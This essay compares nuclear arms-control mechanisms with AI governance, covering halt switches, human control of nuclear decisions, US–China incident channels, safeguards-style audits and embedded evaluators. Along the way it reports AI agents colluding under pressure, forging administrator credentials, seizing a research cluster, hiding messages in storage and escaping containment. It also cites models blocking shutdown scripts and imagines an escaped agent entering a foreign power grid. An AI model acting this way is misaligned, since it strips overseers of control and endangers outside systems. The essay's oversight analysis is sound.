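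The two-person rule assumes that the second person might refuse. Copies of one model have the same training and may have the same faults. During the July attack, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could lead one another into misconduct. A second model can be a useful reviewer, but it is independent only if it differs from the first and the first can't pressure it.

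Permissive action links are built deep into the weapon and move with it, which is why Ukraine couldn't simply use the warheads it held. Control Room stays on OpenAI's servers, so it could not stop a stolen copy of a model.

An AI shutdown mechanism may have to work on a model that resists it, a problem nuclear locks don't have. In May 2025 the research group Palisade gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure* reports that OpenAI's o3 blocked the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials when it was not explicitly told to allow it, and that Codex-mini did so in 12 of 100 even when it was. These are old models, so the result is weak evidence of how today's would behave. But the models could access the shutdown script, and giving any model that access is a design fault.

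Control Room avoids this fault because it runs outside the research job and doesn't need the model's cooperation, but it must stay out of the model's reach. Blocking all output when the system fails is a good defence against a crash or a crude attack, but not against an agent that leaves the system running and forges a permission. In July, agents forged administrator credentials for Artifactory, and on 19 July they gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in a 2025 speech that kill switches have to be in the hardware because software controls rely on the underlying machine being secure (quoted in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*).

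Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Switching off the first model would not have removed the code and key material that its agents had left in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

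The main limitation of a halt is that it doesn't change the model. The September agent broke out even though its training already penalised that behaviour, and OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could cut attacks on outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. But this reduction doesn't show that a model will accept limits when it can see a way past them, and developers need evidence that it will before they give it access to anything important.

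A research company can accept a switch that blocks everything whenever there is doubt, because a false alarm would lose it only time and money. The generals who resisted permissive action links (PALs) feared that a false alarm could lose a war, and an army that relied on AI in combat would have the same reason to make the switch harder to trigger.

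## Human decisions over nuclear weapons and force

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of these promises is a treaty, and they differ in how much of the process they cover.

### Who has promised what

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint document to the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader.

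The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 included China but was narrower, covering only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Two months earlier, 60 countries at a conference on military AI in Seoul had affirmed human control where AI is involved in nuclear command. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), the 60 included the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia.

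In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand "human control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents, who included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of these had made a similar promise in 2022. They may have objected because the resolution referred to eliminating all nuclear weapons, or because it covered whole command systems.

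At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi used far broader language than the 2024 statement. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese government's account of the talks, which also proposes joint work against the misuse of AI. The phrase in Stan's title applies to AI in general but doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. Donald Trump resisted curbs on AI at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), but the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

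Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not join the 2022 or 2024 statement. The Future of Life Institute counts Russia among the states that have made a similar promise, alone or in a small group. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

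### Five steps from warning to launch

"Human control" can mean something different at each step of a nuclear decision.

| Step | What a machine could do | What human control could require | Do the Biden–Xi words cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out a missile launch from noisy satellite and radar signals | People compare the alarm with a source that doesn't use the same AI | No |
| Assessment | Combine the signals into one picture of who is attacking and with what | Analysts can see and question the underlying data | No |
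| Advice | Rank possible responses and predict their consequences | Advisers form a view of their own | No |
| Order | Decide whether to attack | The leader decides and can refuse | Yes |
| Launch | Pass on the order and fire | Crews check the order and act on it themselves | Arguably |

Shanahan's article treats the agreement as covering both authorising and carrying out a launch. The Future of Life Institute would also physically separate warning and advisory systems from launch systems, so that an error in one couldn't pass directly to the other.

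Armed forces mainly want AI for the first three steps. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep the AI subordinate to people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he proposes that China and the United States break the process into steps and look for red lines both could accept.

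### A decision that rests on a machine's word

Suppose an aide wakes a president with a report of 40 incoming missiles. One AI system has combined the satellite and radar data and estimates a 97% chance that the attack is real. Another has written the briefing and ranked three responses. Checking the raw signals would take an hour, but the president has only eight minutes to decide and picks the first response on the list. A person has made the decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but nobody in the room had time to check whether the first system was right.

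In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. If a system had merged the satellite and radar data into a single figure, he could not have seen that the two disagreed.

His second reason shows how people can help judge an alarm even when they can't check the sensors. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. A leader who knows the rival's politics may estimate the chance of an attack before the alarm better than the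 machine can. But the leader can apply that judgement only if the briefing separates the sensor data from the assumptions built into the software.

Short warning times make human decisions over nuclear weapons harder. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and warns that weapons able to manoeuvre around sensors can cut this to under ten minutes. AI could restore some of that time by speeding up the analysis, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the advantage disappears if both sides use the speed to act faster.

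### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union went further towards automating the last two steps. Its leaders feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines near the Soviet coast, could kill them before they gave a launch order. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop it, said that a senior official would switch it on in a crisis. The system would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them and had lost contact with the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

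Former Soviet officials contradict one another about the officers' role. One general said in 1992 that the system would launch everything automatically, while others said the leadership had rejected full automation as too dangerous. More recent accounts mostly describe people in the bunker, but they would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and a dead telephone line.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader with an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. Automating retaliation may therefore reduce the pressure to act hastily on a warning. But the wording of the pledges leaves a gap, since a leader who switches on such a system could claim to have made the decision in advance.

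### Red lines around nuclear command systems

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose ways to close some of these gaps. Both belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019.

Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to autonomously decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems, and he also wants protection for energy, finance and health care. Their reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone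 else's control, and the country under attack might have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

There is a realistic danger that a government could not quickly explain an intrusion into its missile warning network. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and the government would know much less than OpenAI did.

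Sisson's rule could, however, give a victim more reason to assume that an attack was deliberate, because both countries would have promised that only people will start such attacks. This is a good reason to adopt the rule together with the military hotline that Jiang also proposes. The boundary between nuclear and conventional systems would also need to be defined more carefully, because some satellites serve both forces and an agent sent against one network could end up in the other.

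### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan think that promises to keep a human in the loop give a false sense of security. They propose that states agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then set a measurable limit, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could choose its own mix of people and machines as long as the whole system stayed under the limit.

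They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such rare events with an event tree, which starts from one fault and follows each way that later defences could catch it or miss it. For a false report of an attack, a simple version would be:

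annual launch risk = false reports per year × share that backup systems miss × share that operators miss × share that lead to a launch

If the AI produces a false report once in ten years and each of the three later defences misses 1 in 100 errors, the annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000,000. This fault alone would use up the whole allowance, and an assessor also has to add the risks from every other fault. If the operators trust the AI and miss half of the errors that get past the backups, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, fifty times the limit, even though the number of humans in the loop is the same.

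The method is therefore good at showing why a human check can be nearly worthless, but nobody knows the numbers to put in. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch show only, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk has been below about 1 in 27. Any claim about a risk of one in ten million has to come from estimates for individual parts of the system, including how a frightened president behaves.

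Saltini and Pan accept that the technique handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own. A more modest use, comparing a state's command system with and without a proposed AI component, seems achievable because many of the unknown numbers would be the same in both calculations. The state could then reject a component that increased the risk, even without knowing the total risk.

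### Autonomous weapons and a shared definition

Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. He concedes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining it in practice needs more research on how armed forces actually use AI.

Diplomats have debated human control over the use of force for more than a decade in talks on weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts who draft the instrument will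 also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention under which the talks were held works by consensus, so one country can block a text. In October, 163 states in the UN committee on disarmament, which decides by majority, had called for negotiations.

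Agreement on the phrase "human control" means little by itself. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Chinese defence spokesman insisted that all relevant weapon systems remain under human control. Yet China had abstained in 2023 when the UN First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report on states' views (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The Red Cross makes a more concrete proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the rest.

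Using a single definition of a human decision for both nuclear and conventional weapons may be a mistake. AI Frontiers reports that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. A standard that required independent evidence and long deliberation for each decision would rule out that kind of campaign, so armed forces that fight this way would reject it. A standard loose enough for them to accept might allow a president to launch nuclear weapons based only on a machine's output. The nuclear powers could agree on a stricter definition for nuclear weapons alone, without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

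### A promise that costs little and is hard to check

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi easily agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions because leaders would never give that control to a machine. Politicians trust their own judgement, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

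This argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive and has time to think. But Soviet leaders considered full automation because they feared they would not live to make the decision, and new weapons that shorten the warning time could revive that fear. A commitment to human control is easiest to obtain before any government is tempted to break it. Sun sees the Biden–Xi statement as a base for bringing in Britain, France and Russia and for covering other strategic weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment, preferably binding, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in November 2026 that governments had made no formal commitments of this kind. Domestically, the US defence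 act for 2025 does call for keeping a human in the loop.

The pledges are also very hard to verify. Inspectors can't observe an algorithm the way they can count missiles, and states keep their command systems secret. Even an inspector who watched an officer at a console wouldn't know whether the officer felt free to overrule the system's recommendation.

This may not matter much at the order step. A state that let a machine order a nuclear strike would gain little and could be destroyed because of a software error, so it has its own reasons to keep the promise. The temptation to use AI is greater at the earlier steps, where faster warning and advice could bring a military advantage. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't cover those steps. Perry World House offers a partial answer. Much military AI has commercial origins, so some of its standards and tests are already public, and governments could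 cite them in an agreement without revealing classified programmes. A rival would then know which tests a warning system was supposed to pass, but would still have to trust the reported results.

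## Incident channels and shared safety methods between rivals

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to tell another, quickly and privately, that something dangerous has happened and what it knows about the cause. Rivals can also make such incidents rarer by sharing ways to prevent them. The United States did both with the Soviet Union, and in September 2026 it agreed to set up an AI incident channel with China.

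### From the 1963 hotline to accident notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador as saying he could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on his way to the telegraph office. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed text, so each leader could write in his own language and translators had exact words to work from. The United States used the line during the 1967 and 1973 Arab–Israeli wars to prevent miscalculation, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks (2026).

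The hotline left leaders to decide what was worth a message, whereas the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required them to report certain events. Each side had to notify the other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and risk starting a war. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. The second duty is more interesting for AI because it requires a government to report an incident before it knows who is responsible.

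In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up permanent centres for exchanging such notices. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military hotline since 2008. The military hotline reportedly helped in 2020, when the Chinese armed forces feared a surprise American attack and General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart. But Ruhl notes that China has ignored such hotlines during crises, including the dispute over its spy balloon in 2023.

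### The "Super Intelligence" agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last such talks took place in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that those talks went poorly, partly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

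The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first session in September, as part of trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced that the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. They would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China confirmed the channel and the November talks but kept its own term, and that its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

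The text leaves out nearly everything that the 1971 agreement specified. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. InfoCom reported that the announcement also gave no starting date.

| | US–Soviet agreement of 1971 | US–China channel of 2026 |
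|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | Listed nuclear accidents, warning-system alarms and certain missile launches | "SI incidents", with no definition |
| How it travels | Mainly over the 1963 hotline if urgent | Not stated |
| What else the sender must do | Try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | Not stated |
| Start | On signature | No date given |

It is also unclear who would answer. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier who deals with trade are in charge of the talks, while the two armed forces are to get a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News. A government under attack by an AI agent may not know whether a company or an army is running the agent, and so which channel to use.

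The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

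On 21 November, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two governments had confirmed the next AI session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place or the channel is working yet.

### An agent inside a foreign power grid

Suppose an American company is testing whether a new model can break into the software that runs power grids. At two in the morning, an agent escapes from the test. It finds that a Chinese grid operator uses the same software, then breaks in to see how the real system responds. Three hours later, the operator's staff notice that someone is creating administrator accounts. By noon, Chinese analysts have connected the intruder's rented servers in Singapore to the American company.

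This looks to officials in Beijing like preparation for sabotage. If the channel had a trigger like the 1971 rule on interference, they would send the times and addresses of the intrusion and ask whether the United States recognised it. The American duty officer probably wouldn't recognise it, since even OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents at Hugging Face. American law might not require a company to report such a break-in quickly. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A channel between governments therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to alert a national duty officer within about an hour of losing control of an agent that can reach the internet.

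The rule also needs a threshold, because an officer who received notices about every minor escape would soon stop reading them carefully. A sensible threshold would require notice only when an agent has entered a system in the other country or when nobody knows where it has gone.

In their first reply, American officials should promise only what they can deliver, such as a halt to the company's tests and another message in two hours. Once the company has found the agent, officials can send a fuller message with the time of the escape, the systems the agent entered, anything it changed and the accounts it created. They should also report whether copies might still be running.

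China then has to decide whether to believe this. Suppose its officials consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. An apology costs little, so the United States might send one 90% of the time after an accident and 60% of the time after a deliberate attack. Receiving it raises the probability of an accident only to

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

Now suppose the message also lists every account and backdoor, and the grid operator confirms that the list is correct. A government that had attacked on purpose would lose its access by sending the list, so it might do so only 5% of the time, compared with 80% after an accident. The same calculation then gives a 94% probability that the incident was an accident. These figures are invented, but they show why the channel should carry technical details that the receiver can check. The American government would hesitate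 to send them, because the list also reveals how the model got in.

A country could also attack deliberately and blame an escaped AI agent. That excuse would become less convincing each time it was used, especially if the two sides kept a shared record of incidents. The American and Soviet navies did something similar under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, meeting every year to review dangerous encounters.

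The receiver must also be sure who sent the message. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Because AI can now imitate a voice, an encrypted text link like the 1963 one would be safer than the "red telephone" that people have compared the new channel to.

### Helping a rival lock its weapons

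In the early 1960s the United States had permissive action links, the coded locks for nuclear weapons, and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too. A Soviet officer who fired without orders would have killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior lawyer at the Defense Department, described the locks in a public speech. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

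Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared this case with later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that more complex safety techniques require more trust to share. Soviet engineers who knew that a coded lock was possible and useful could design their own. More advanced techniques depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that experts can't fully write down. To pass it on, specialists have to work together for long periods and answer questions that come close to secrets, which they will do only with people they trust.

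Russian and American weapons scientists had begun to build that trust before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In the 1990s, American laboratories could then help Russian ones guard and account for nuclear material, and the United States supplied equipment to protect warheads in transit.

The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with China in the 1990s. American and Chinese weapons scientists had much less experience working together, and a short programme of exchanges between their laboratories ended amid accusations of Chinese spying. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likewise concludes that a lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China, and later with Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

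There are too few cases to separate the effect of trust between scientists from the effect of politics. In the 1990s, for example, Russia was poor and wanted help, and the United States feared that Russian weapons would be lost or stolen. Still, the distinction between an idea and a skill explains how the United States could help the Soviet Union within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when there was hardly any trust.

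### Which AI safety methods can be shared

Some AI safety methods are as easy to pass on as the idea of a coded lock. OpenAI has published the principle behind its halt system, Control Room, which is that there is no output without confirmed permission, so a Chinese company can build its own version without contact with OpenAI. Training a model to stay honest under pressure is harder to pass on, like the advanced warhead techniques, because much of the skill comes from failed experiments.

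Sharing AI safety methods carries a risk that sharing coded locks mostly avoided, because a safety method can also make a model more capable. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It can make a model safer, but it can also train one to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can be used to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

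Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation by whether they would advance AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage. They consider verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. For example, a method of proving how much compute a company used does not improve its model. But a rival that helped build the method could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. They therefore suggest developing the method in public and paying people who find flaws.

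Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, for example, a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on who should receive which information. The US–China channel has no such definition or rules, and drafting them would reveal very little about either country's models.

RAND suggests that avoiding technical cooperation altogether may be safer. It prefers topics such as incident reporting, where the United States could learn from China because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required it in some form. MacCarthy and Schonander want much more cooperation, with the two governments exchanging testing protocols and methods for aligning and containing models. Bessent has moved towards their position, saying he expects to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

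The disagreement is smaller if methods are considered separately from the material used to carry them out. Telling Chinese officials to test a model with its refusals removed reveals nothing new, because OpenAI's published policy already describes this, but giving them a set of serious browser flaws with working attacks would be reckless.

Sometimes, though, the capability that protects software can also be used to attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos, a model that had found unknown software flaws, but would let selected organisations use it to repair their systems. Anthropic expanded access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to join. Chinese hospitals and banks could have used Mythos to fix their software, but anyone with the same access could have used it to look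 for flaws in American software.

RAND also worries that giving China "seatbelts and brakes" would let it drive faster. American officials withheld permissive action links from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Similarly, an army that trusted its AI more might use it for more dangerous tasks. This is a serious objection to sharing methods that make military AI dependable, but a weak one to sharing a definition of an incident. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

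### Agreements that restrain no one

Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks distinguishes them from arms control because they neither limit what a country may build nor provide for verification or enforcement. The US–China agreement fits that description, and Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

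Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much for now. They prefer "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safety practice because it sees the benefit, whatever the other does. This is easier to agree on, but no commitment would stop a government that sees an advantage in taking a risk.

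An incident channel can still work under those conditions, because neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake. It doesn't help when an attack is intentional, and governments can easily abandon such measures. Under the Vienna Document, European and North American states exchange information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing its own. War on the Rocks suggests that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning, but this one came far too late, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

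The most basic doubt about the new channel is whether anyone will answer. Operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature. The United States and China could test the new channel the same way at almost no cost, and would then learn of a failure to answer before a crisis.

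## Audits and inspections

Most of the standards described so far depend on companies or governments reporting truthfully on themselves. The IAEA partly addresses the same problem through nuclear safeguards, which use records and inspections to check whether a state is telling the truth about its peaceful nuclear material.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant's operator keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and measures its stock from time to time. Inspectors then look for a shortfall:

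material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109, one kilogram is missing.

An ordinary power station should have no nuclear material unaccounted for, because its fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, so its operator has to measure liquids and powders, and some material sticks in the pipes. In a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant's accounts were 206 kilograms short after about 25 years of operation. Officials later revised the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating.

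During visits, nuclear inspectors count items, take samples and compare the results with the operator's records. They also put seals on containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, they don't need to measure the contents again.

The IAEA sets goals for how much missing nuclear material it should detect, and how soon. The amount is called the significant quantity, and the time depends roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

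| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

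For the most dangerous nuclear material, inspectors' target time for detecting a theft is longer than the time needed to make weapon parts. A state that had plutonium metal and everything else ready could finish the parts before inspectors noticed that it had taken the metal from its own stores.

The greater weakness is that the accounts start from the state's own declaration, so even perfect accounts at every declared plant would miss material made at a secret one. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in place, while Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at the same site that the inspectors didn't visit.

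In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state declares much more and lets inspectors into more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may contain particles of uranium enriched beyond what the state has declared. But the protocol binds only the states that accept it.

### The White House Accord

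The US government has asked AI companies to arrange their own inspections. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia.

The accord calls for four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

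The text names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies make those choices themselves. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could truthfully say they had complied. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). All six signatories are American companies, so the accord doesn't cover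 the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models.

The board committee is better than nothing, since directors can overrule a chief executive. But they answer to shareholders, who lose money when a model comes out late.

### Evaluators who stay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company host a team of embedded evaluators, who have continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Embedded evaluators can notice problems that nobody asked about, whereas an ordinary auditor answers a set question at a set time, mostly from documents that the company provides.

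The break-in at Hugging Face shows why continuing access for evaluators could matter. An annual audit could easily have missed the two months of warning signs inside OpenAI, but an evaluator who read the staff's internal messages might have asked why the runs were continuing.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticise these redactions publicly but can't reveal the redacted material.

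Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors, however, have legal authority, and a bank can't pick a different regulator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including owning no shares in the company, as one requirement for evaluators, but Anthropic still decides who comes in and what they see.

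### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 20 October METR published its assessment of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August. That part covers models that pursue harmful goals of their own in high-stakes settings. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, based on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and little to Anthropic's alignment training and protections. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion therefore applies to the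 July models and can't be extended to much stronger ones.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their work "relatively lightweight", and did not yet have the access that the embedded team received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It did neither, though METR made small wording changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

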